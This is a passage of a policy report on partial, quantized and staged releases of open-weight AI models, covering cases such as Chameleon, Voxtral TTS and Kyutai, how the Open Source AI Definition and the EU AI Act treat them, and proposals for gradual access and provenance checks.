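| gpt-oss-120b | 116.8 billion | 65.3 GB | 4.5 | 234 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision | 305 billion | 168 GB | 4.4 | 610 GB |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | about 1 trillion | about 594 GB | 4.8 | about 2,000 GB |

Kimi K2 Thinking in 16 bits would not fit on a machine with eight B200 chips, each with 183 GB of usable memory. At its published size, it fits with more than half the memory left over. Low precision widens access to models this large, because a hospital or university might not be able to run them otherwise.

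DeepSeek's earlier practice also suggests that it did not want to restrict users. It released DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 only in 8-bit form, because it had trained the model that way, and included a program to convert the weights to 16 bits for people who wanted to experiment.

A commercial competitor can still build on a model released at low precision. Cursor, for example, made Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, a native 4-bit model.

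Miqu is stored at low precision, like the models from OpenAI, Moonshot and DeepSeek, but it was made differently. Mistral finished its model first and then gave customers a copy with rounded weights. The other three developers prepared their models for low precision and published the version they meant people to use. No major developer appears to have deliberately published a quantized copy of a leading model while keeping a meaningfully better full-precision version for itself, so the evidence about that strategy comes from the Miqu leak and from laboratory measurements.

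### Chameleon without image output

Developers have more often left out a function. Meta's internal version of Chameleon could take in and generate both text and images. The versions it released for research in June 2024, with 7 and 34 billion weights, accepted both but produced only text. Meta said it wasn't releasing the image-generating model at that time, and acknowledged that risks remained despite its safety work.

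Within about three weeks of Chameleon's release, the Anole project published a version that it had trained slightly further to generate images and illustrated text. The project relied largely on examples to show how well the model worked, and nobody outside Meta could compare it directly with the withheld version.

Chameleon's design helps explain why its image output was restored so quickly. The model turns images into tokens and processes them in the same sequence and layers as words. Much of what it had learned about images was therefore needed to read them, and Meta released those weights. Meta had mostly disabled image output rather than removed the underlying ability. A developer who wants to withhold a function should find out how much of it the remaining weights share, because the size of the missing part is a poor guide to how hard it is to replace.

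### Voxtral TTS without the voice encoder

Mistral left out an actual component when it released Voxtral TTS, a text-to-speech model, on March 26, 2026. The full system can imitate a person's voice after hearing a few seconds of it. *Voxtral TTS* (2026), the company's technical paper, explains how:

1. An encoder turns 3 to 30 seconds of someone's speech into audio tokens. Each second becomes 12.5 frames of 37 tokens.
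2. A language model reads those tokens and the text to be spoken, and predicts one token for each frame of new speech. This token mainly concerns what the voice is saying.
3. A smaller model fills in the other 36 tokens of the frame, which describe how it sounds.
4. A decoder turns the finished tokens into audio.

The public version has no encoder. Users choose among 20 preset voices, for which Mistral supplies ready-made data, and the rest of the system works normally. If they provide a recording of another voice, the program stops with an error, because the public weights "omit the encoder", as vLLM's *mistralai/Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603* explains. (vLLM is a free program for running models.)

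The missing encoder is small. Mistral's *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026) lists 3.4 billion weights for the language model, 390 million for the smaller model, and 300 million for the encoder and decoder together. Since the decoder mirrors the encoder, the encoder should have about 150 million weights, or less than 4 percent of the total. Unlike the hidden layers in SOLID, the encoder is used for only one function, so the public model runs without a server or sealed hardware.

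In Mistral's human evaluations, Voxtral did best at voice cloning. Listeners preferred it to a product from the speech company ElevenLabs in 68.4 percent of comparisons when both systems cloned a voice, and in 58.3 percent when each used its company's default voices. Researchers can't repeat the cloning comparison with the public weights alone.

Few of the descriptions around the release made the omission clear, so a reader could easily have missed it until the error appeared. Mistral's paper says the company is releasing "the model weights", and VentureBeat's *Mistral AI just released a text-to-speech model it says beats ElevenLabs* (2026) called them "the full model weights". Mistral's announcement more carefully described the public version as a model "with several reference voices", and the download page, *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, directs people who want other voices to Mistral's own platform.

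Mistral gave no reason for leaving the encoder out. One likely reason is fear of misuse, since criminals can use cloned voices to impersonate relatives or managers. Another is money. Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* (2026) notes that this model's licence, unlike those of earlier Voxtral models, doesn't allow commercial use, and that Mistral sells commercial access for $0.016 per 1,000 characters. Mistral says the model inherits its non-commercial terms from the recordings behind the preset voices, but that doesn't explain why it left out the encoder.

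Developers on Reddit and other forums complained about the missing voice customization, but the model still had users. Its download page at one point showed 86,736 downloads in a month, 12 quantized versions and four fine-tuned ones. These figures don't show how many people used the model or how many of them wanted only the preset voices.

An outsider later restored approximate voice cloning with about an hour of computing on a personal computer, according to a summary by daily.dev. Mistral's paid service is much more convenient because it needs only a short recording, so a business with many voices still has a good reason to pay for it. The delay matters less to someone who wants to impersonate one particular person.

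An impersonator also doesn't need to use Voxtral. vLLM's *Text-To-Speech* lists ten downloadable speech models or families, and eight of them can clone a voice from a recording. One has only 100 million weights, and another works in more than 600 languages. Leaving out the encoder may have kept Mistral's own model from being used in some frauds, but it can't have done much to limit voice cloning in general, and it was more effective at separating the free product from the paid one.

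Mistral's documentation page *Voxtral TTS* marks the model as deprecated from October 31, 2026 and recommends a successor, which Mistral offers on its platform with preset or cloned voices. People who downloaded the older model can keep using it because the published parts don't depend on Mistral's servers, but customers who rely on the hosted cloning have to follow the company's schedule.

### Kyutai's voice models

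Kyutai, a non-profit laboratory in Paris, had made a similar choice in July 2025, when it published a text-to-speech model without the component that turns a recording into data describing the speaker's voice. Kyutai said it withheld the component so that people's voices would be cloned only with their consent. It instead published ready-made voices and invited volunteers to donate recordings of their own.

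Kyutai's release is the best candidate for one whose missing component stayed missing, since no restoration of it became as widely known as Anole. Volunteers could add new voices through Kyutai, so users got some variety without being able to copy any voice they chose. Kyutai could also check consent, which it could not have done if it had published the component.

But it's hard to tell whether the omission was difficult to overcome or few people tried. Other downloadable models could already clone voices, so anyone who wanted to do that could use one of them. People would put much more effort into replacing a missing component if the model had no good substitute.

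Kyutai later relaxed the policy. In January 2026 it released Pocket TTS, a model with only about 100 million weights that can clone voices on an ordinary laptop. Users must accept conditions to download the version with cloning, but anyone can download a version without it. These conditions are as hard to enforce as those for Meta's first LLaMA. The original omission may still have been worthwhile if it gave Kyutai time to see how people used the earlier model.

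### How far a few cases can be trusted

Outsiders restored at least rough versions of Chameleon's missing image output, the unreleased gpt-oss base model and Voxtral's missing voice cloning, but not Kyutai's withheld voice component. Even if these four cases were a random sample of all such releases, three out of four would be compatible with a true restoration rate anywhere from about 19 to 99 percent.

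The reported cases aren't a random sample, because successful restorations attract attention. Someone who gets a missing function working can publish the result, and journalists may write about it, while someone who gives up after a month usually publishes nothing. If outsiders tried to restore 20 omissions and succeeded with five, the public would hear mostly about the five.

A lack of public reports of anyone restoring a missing function is weak evidence that nobody has done it, particularly when the function is valuable. A criminal who restores one has no reason to announce it, and a company that rebuilds a competitor's missing part may prefer to keep quiet.

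The restorations also varied in quality, so they were not equally serious failures for the developer. Anole produced images, but Meta still had the original image model. The Voxtral workaround was slow and approximate. A developer protecting a paid service may be able to tolerate an inferior copy, but even a slow and imperfect one could defeat the purpose if the developer was trying to prevent a single serious misuse.

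The stakes in these cases were also modest. They involved pictures, voices and a chatbot's manner of answering, and users could find substitutes for most of these elsewhere. None of these developers removed a component that gave a leading model, say, advanced skill in virology and then published the rest. Attackers would have more reason to rebuild such a component, but it might also be much harder to rebuild than a voice encoder, and no public release has yet tested this.

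## How developers, open-source definitions and regulators treat these releases

The texts that determine whether a developer can call a release open source, and what European law requires of that developer, describe published weights in only a few words. Their key passages don't mention rounding, missing layers or keys, so several answers in this section are inferences from more general wording.

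### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. The definition requires that anyone be able to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must also supply the system in the form people would prefer for modifying it. That means the weights, the code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

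Most open-weight models, quantized or not, fall short of open-source definitions because their developers disclose too little about the training data. OpenAI, for example, withheld most details of the data it used to train gpt-oss.

A developer that supplied the code and the data information but published only a 4-bit copy of the weights, keeping the 16-bit originals, would probably not meet the definition. The definition doesn't specify a precision, but it requires the "preferred form" for making changes, and a developer with the 16-bit weights would normally start from those. The condition comes from software licensing, where it stops a company from handing over a compiled program and keeping the readable source code. People can fine-tune a 4-bit copy with good results, but that doesn't make it the preferred form. A native low-precision release has a better claim, since the low-bit weights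 are the finished product.

A release with missing layers more clearly fails the open-source definition, because the developer hasn't supplied all the weights. Any design that requires users to get permission for each request also clearly fails. Tiered Language Models, which use a secret rearrangement of the weights, are harder to classify because the public arrangement is a complete working model. But to qualify, the developer would have to describe all the training data, including the private data behind the hidden ability, and publish the code that trained it. This would reveal much of what the secret arrangement protects.

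### The European exemption for open-source models

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, usually whoever develops the model and places it on the European market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets those duties. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, enforcement includes fines from August 2, 2026.

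A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. If training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the Act presumes the model poses systemic risk, and the provider must also test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

The open-source exemption applies only to models below the systemic-risk level. To qualify, a provider must use a free and open-source licence and publish the model's "parameters, including the weights", along with information on its architecture and use. The provider then doesn't have to keep technical documentation for regulators, supply documentation to companies that build on the model or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

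A developer can't move a model into a lower regulatory class by quantising it. The guidelines list quantisation among the techniques a provider uses to develop a model, and treat everything the provider does after pre-training as part of the same model's lifecycle. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ calculations therefore keeps its systemic-risk status whether its weights are stored at 16 bits or two. The provider must also assess risks throughout the model's lifecycle, which suggests that it should test the quantised copy as well as the original.

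The exemption requires public weights, but the Act doesn't mention precision, so it is unclear whether a 4-bit copy meets this condition if the developer keeps the originals. It could, because the rounded numbers are the weights of the file that people download, and a free licence lets anyone use, change and share that file. But if the copy and the original count as one model, that model's exact weights aren't public. The first reading seems more plausible, because developers rarely publish every version of a model, and the stricter reading would deny the exemption to anyone who kept back an earlier one, such as a base model.

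The guidelines come closer to settling the case of a model that needs a paid server to run its missing layers. The exemption requires that users pay nothing, and under the guidelines, having to buy a service "without which the model would not work" counts as payment. A model with a free server might not qualify for the exemption either, because requiring users to hand over personal data also counts as payment, unless the provider uses the data only to keep the model secure. A hospital that sends data derived from patient records to the missing layers would probably be handing over personal data.

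Putting the withheld layers in protected hardware at the hospital avoids that problem, but their weights still aren't public. The provider also still has its duties, because the guidelines give copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure as an example of placing it on the market.

The rules for general-purpose models probably don't cover Mistral's Voxtral TTS, the clearest partial release so far, with or without its voice encoder. The guidelines give a model trained only to turn text into speech as an example of one that isn't general-purpose, even if its training took 10²⁴ calculations. If the rules did apply, Voxtral TTS's non-commercial licence would disqualify it from the exemption.

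The table covers the case where the developer publishes the other information each text requires, uses a free licence where possible, and has a general-purpose model below the systemic-risk level.

| Release | Open Source AI Definition | EU exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized copy, with the originals withheld | Probably not (inference) | Probably (inference) |
| Native low-precision release | Probably (inference) | Very probably (inference) |
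| Missing layers on the developer's paid server | No, because weights are missing | No, under the guidelines' wording on paid services |
| Missing layers in protected hardware | No, because weights are missing | Almost certainly not (inference) |
| Tiered Language Model, with the key withheld | Probably not (inference) | Unclear: it depends on whether the two arrangements count as one model |
| Encrypted weights, with keys for approved users | No, because users need permission | No, because the public can't freely use or change the model |

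A release's licence can matter more than its weights. Under the guidelines, a licence may not restrict use once a product passes a certain number of users, but it may require attribution. The Kimi K2.5 licence combines the two by requiring large products to display the model's name, and the guidelines don't specify which rule applies.

### When someone else quantizes the model

Most quantized files come from people other than the model's developer. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, the Commission uses the amount of computing used for the modification, with a threshold of one third of the amount used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original amount, and the model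 doesn't pose systemic risk, the threshold is one third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² calculations.

Quantization comes nowhere near it. Simple rounding involves no training at all. A method such as AWQ or GPTQ also runs sample text through the model, at about two calculations per weight for each token. With a million tokens and 70 billion weights, that comes to

$$2 \times (70 \times 10^9) \times 10^6 = 1.4 \times 10^{17},$$

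or about one part in 240,000 of the limit. Ordinary fine-tuning stays below it too. Training takes about six calculations per weight for each token, so 100 million tokens would use roughly one part in 800.

The amount of computing that rounding uses is a poor guide to its effect on safety, though. Rounding takes almost none, yet in experiments by Zhang and colleagues it brought back most of the text that models had supposedly unlearned. If it also brought back hazardous knowledge, the change might be significant enough to make whoever rounded the model a provider, even with so little computing. The Commission is unlikely to take that view, because it says in its FAQ that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, which it ties to the one-third threshold.

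Responsibility more plausibly stays with the original developer. The guidelines justify the one-third threshold partly on the grounds that the original provider of a systemic-risk model can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change its risks. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of small, routine modifications, and rounding to 4 bits is among the most routine.

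Cursor's Composer 2 is an example of a modification that exceeds the limit. According to the company's vice-president, about a quarter of the computing behind the model came from Kimi K2.5. Cursor therefore used about three times as much computing as the original training did, which is nine times the limit, and would count as the provider of Composer 2 in Europe. Its documentation duties would cover only its own changes.

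### What developers report doing

Casper and colleagues read the technical documentation for 16 models or model families to see how prominent open-weight developers describe their safeguards. Ten were language models released in 2025, each the most downloaded from one of the ten leading organizations on Hugging Face. They chose the other six, which generate images or video, because earlier studies had linked such models to deepfakes.

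None of the 16 reports mentioned staged deployment, model provenance (methods for tracing where a model came from) or training a model to resist tampering. Only OpenAI reported testing what its model could do after hostile fine-tuning. The most common measure was filtering or otherwise selecting training data for safety. Six of the ten language-model reports mentioned it, two of them in no more than three sentences.

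Casper and colleagues stress that developers may have taken measures they didn't report. NVIDIA, for instance, helped write the main standard for signing models, but the report on its Nemotron-Nano model doesn't mention provenance. Still, if developers regarded staged release or tracing as an important part of their safety case, they would probably have mentioned it in at least one of the 16 reports.

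The researchers also say that split inference, hardware locking and homomorphic encryption are not "open-weight" in the traditional sense, because they don't let users run the full model independently.

### Proposals for widening access gradually

Since that survey, a new developer, Thinking Machines, has published a hostile fine-tuning test and a plan for staged release. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company decided to publish two language models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026. The company ran its own tests and gave four outside organizations early access to Inkling. It also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and measured their skill in biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. These versions did no better than comparable models already available to download, so the company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material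 risk.

For stronger models, Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages. A small group would first use the model through the company's servers, and the general public would follow under monitoring. Hosted fine-tuning would let users adapt the model without holding its weights, and the company could publish the weights last. Along the way, defenders would get special access to find and patch weaknesses before attackers had the model, and vetted safety researchers would get special access to examine its inner workings. At each point, the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supports, and it might never publish the weights.

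Hosted fine-tuning takes the middle position among these stages, which don't include quantized or partial weights. Its practical advantage over both is that the company can watch for misuse and withdraw access. Thinking Machines argues that hosted fine-tuning captures most of the benefits of openness. The company has a commercial interest in that view because it runs a hosted fine-tuning service, Tinker, and such a service doesn't help a hospital that can't send its data outside. Thinking Machines hasn't yet said what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next.

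Comparing each model with those already public can miss a gradual rise in total risk. If every developer publishes a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, each release may look harmless by comparison. Thinking Machines accepts that a finding of no added danger is "important but not sufficient".

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiers of access based on demonstrated safety. Most models would remain open to everyone. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download the weights, as with some medical datasets. Others could work with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that never gives them the weights. The thresholds don't exist yet, and the proposal relies on government AI safety institutes to develop them.

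If a developer let only approved researchers download the weights, one dishonest recipient could still leak them, as happened with Mistral's Miqu. The release would also probably lose the EU exemption, because the guidelines describe access as a right of "anyone interested", although they allow a developer to verify users for safety reasons.

Özcan and colleagues come closer than Thinking Machines to discussing quantized or partial release. They suggest research on weights that only a key holder can modify, and expect that better watermarks and tracing could eventually make it safe to release more capable models. They also ask whether some future models will be too dangerous for any open tier.

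Another option is to keep the leading model closed and publish a smaller related model. In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose requiring this by law. Within one to three months of launching a leading model, a company would have to release an "analog" with 0.5 to 5 percent as many weights, trained on the same data and then distilled from the larger model. For a model with a trillion weights, the analog would have 5 to 50 billion. Outside researchers could use the analog to develop safety methods, which the company would then apply to the full model.

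The proposal depends on such methods carrying over from small models to large ones. In one experiment that Upadhyay and colleagues cite, researchers suppressed a planted harmful behaviour in a model with 0.5 billion weights by adjusting its internal values. When they translated the adjustment to models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, the behaviour fell from nearly 100 percent of trials to below 5 percent. Another study carried adjustments from models with 1 and 3 billion weights to one with 8 billion. The results are encouraging, but the larger models were at most eight times the size of the smaller ones, while the law would rely on methods carrying over to models 20 to 200 times larger.

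The cost estimate also looks too low. Upadhyay and colleagues put an 8-billion-weight analog at $92,759, including 5,700 chip-hours to train it from scratch. If each chip sustains 400 trillion calculations a second, an ordinary model of that size could process

$$\frac{5{,}700 \times 3{,}600 \times (4 \times 10^{14})}{6 \times (8 \times 10^9)} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{11}$$

tokens, or 170 billion. Leading models train on trillions, and the analog is supposed to use the same data. With 15 trillion tokens, the training would cost about $6 million at the same price per hour. That is still a small share of a budget of hundreds of millions.

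An analog would give researchers something to study while revealing little that a competitor could use. But for someone who wants to run a leading model privately, it would be a much weaker substitute than a 4-bit copy of that model.

### The July 2026 argument over open weights

Many companies took public positions on open weights in July 2026, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to the performance of leading American models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and others signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open weights, and Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) puts the number of signatories at 235. Both sides have a financial interest, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and many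 signatories sell chips, hosting or software for running downloaded ones.

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), Microsoft's letter, treats release as a choice between open and closed. It defines open-weight models as models that anyone can download, inspect, modify and run on their own infrastructure. That definition covers a quantized copy but not a model with missing layers, though the signatories discuss neither. They concede that modified versions of a published model are hard to trace.

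Anthropic replied on July 27 with a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who denied ever having called for a ban. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He touches on an intermediate form only briefly, when he mentions research on "modular training strategies" as a possible way to make open-weight models safer.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes that research, which the company AE Studio carried out with Anthropic. The method, called GRAM, adds a group of extra neurons to every layer for each sensitive subject. Training then works like this:

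1. On ordinary text, the model learns in the usual way.
2. On text about a sensitive subject, such as virology, the training program freezes the general weights and changes only the virology group.
3. After training, the developer can delete the virology group, and most of the model's special knowledge of the subject goes with it.

With four subjects, each either kept or deleted, one training run produces 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. The researchers tested seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. At every size, deleting a subject's group of weights worked about as well as never training on that subject, and it didn't reduce general performance. For an attacker with a small amount of data, restoring the deleted knowledge was about as hard as if the developer had filtered it out from the start.

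A developer could publish the general weights and keep the sensitive groups for approved users. This partial release would run without a server or special hardware. AE Studio presents the method as a way out of an "all-or-nothing choice" between publishing a full model and withholding it. The public file doesn't contain the sensitive weights, so a leaked key can't unlock every copy, which is an advantage over Tiered Language Models. But the tests measured how well the models predict text, and nobody has tried the method on a leading model. Some dangerous skills may also depend too much on general knowledge to be separated from it.

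### The case for full release and the case for none

A supporter of full release can argue that the middle options mostly burden honest users. A hospital using a model with missing layers depends on the developer's server or hardware, while an attacker can switch to another downloadable model. Full weights let companies adapt a model without depending on one supplier, and let outsiders examine it for flaws that its developer missed or would prefer not to disclose. The signatories add that defenders need models as strong as those the attackers use, and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. If a comparable model is already public, withholding another one gives up these benefits for very little safety.

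The case for releasing no weights is that a mistake would be permanent, because a developer can't monitor a published model, keep its safeguards in place or withdraw it. Amodei worries that a capable enough model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. If so, even one misuse could outweigh much ordinary benefit, and most users could get that benefit through a hosted service that the developer can shut off. Publishing a quantized copy would be no safer, because 4-bit models keep most of their ability. Amodei doesn't draw this conclusion about open weights in general, and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good.

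The disagreement depends on how quickly defenders can act. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days of a model finding it, so wide access may well help defenders in cybersecurity. The signatories base their argument about defenders on that field, and it is much weaker for biology because vaccines take far longer. The case for withholding a model is weak if it adds nothing to what people can already download, and strong if it is the first that could guide a non-expert through making a pandemic virus.

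### Barring Chinese models from federal contracts

The Republican chairs of two US House committees have recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, as The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor among the American companies using these models, and warned that removing the models later would take years. They also want the United States to build up its own open models.

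Such a rule would need a way to recognize a Chinese model after someone had changed it. A list of banned file hashes would be nearly useless, because anyone can quantize a model, which changes its hash. A list of banned names would miss renamed models such as Composer 2, which Cursor launched without saying it was based on Kimi.

Tests of a model's ancestry would work much better. Because the Chinese developers' weights are public, an inspector would need only the contractor's weights to compare the two, and neither rounding nor ordinary fine-tuning should hide the link. Checking one contractor's model against a list of Chinese models is a far smaller job than mapping the ancestry of every model on a site like Hugging Face, which would take millions of comparisons and which Casper and colleagues consider impractical with current methods. Merged models are harder to trace, and a contractor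 that uses another company's hosted model may have no weights to show.

The government would also have to decide how much of a model can come from a Chinese one before it is barred. A rule against any model built on Chinese weights would bar Composer 2, while one that borrowed Europe's one-third threshold might treat it as a new American model. Distillation is another problem, because an American company could train its own model on a Chinese model's answers. The result would contain no Chinese weights but might have picked up some of the Chinese model's behaviour.

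The most workable version would probably require contractors to declare which model they started from and what they did to it, with signed records where these exist. Inspectors could then compare weights to catch false declarations, but they would have little chance of catching a contractor who concealed distillation.
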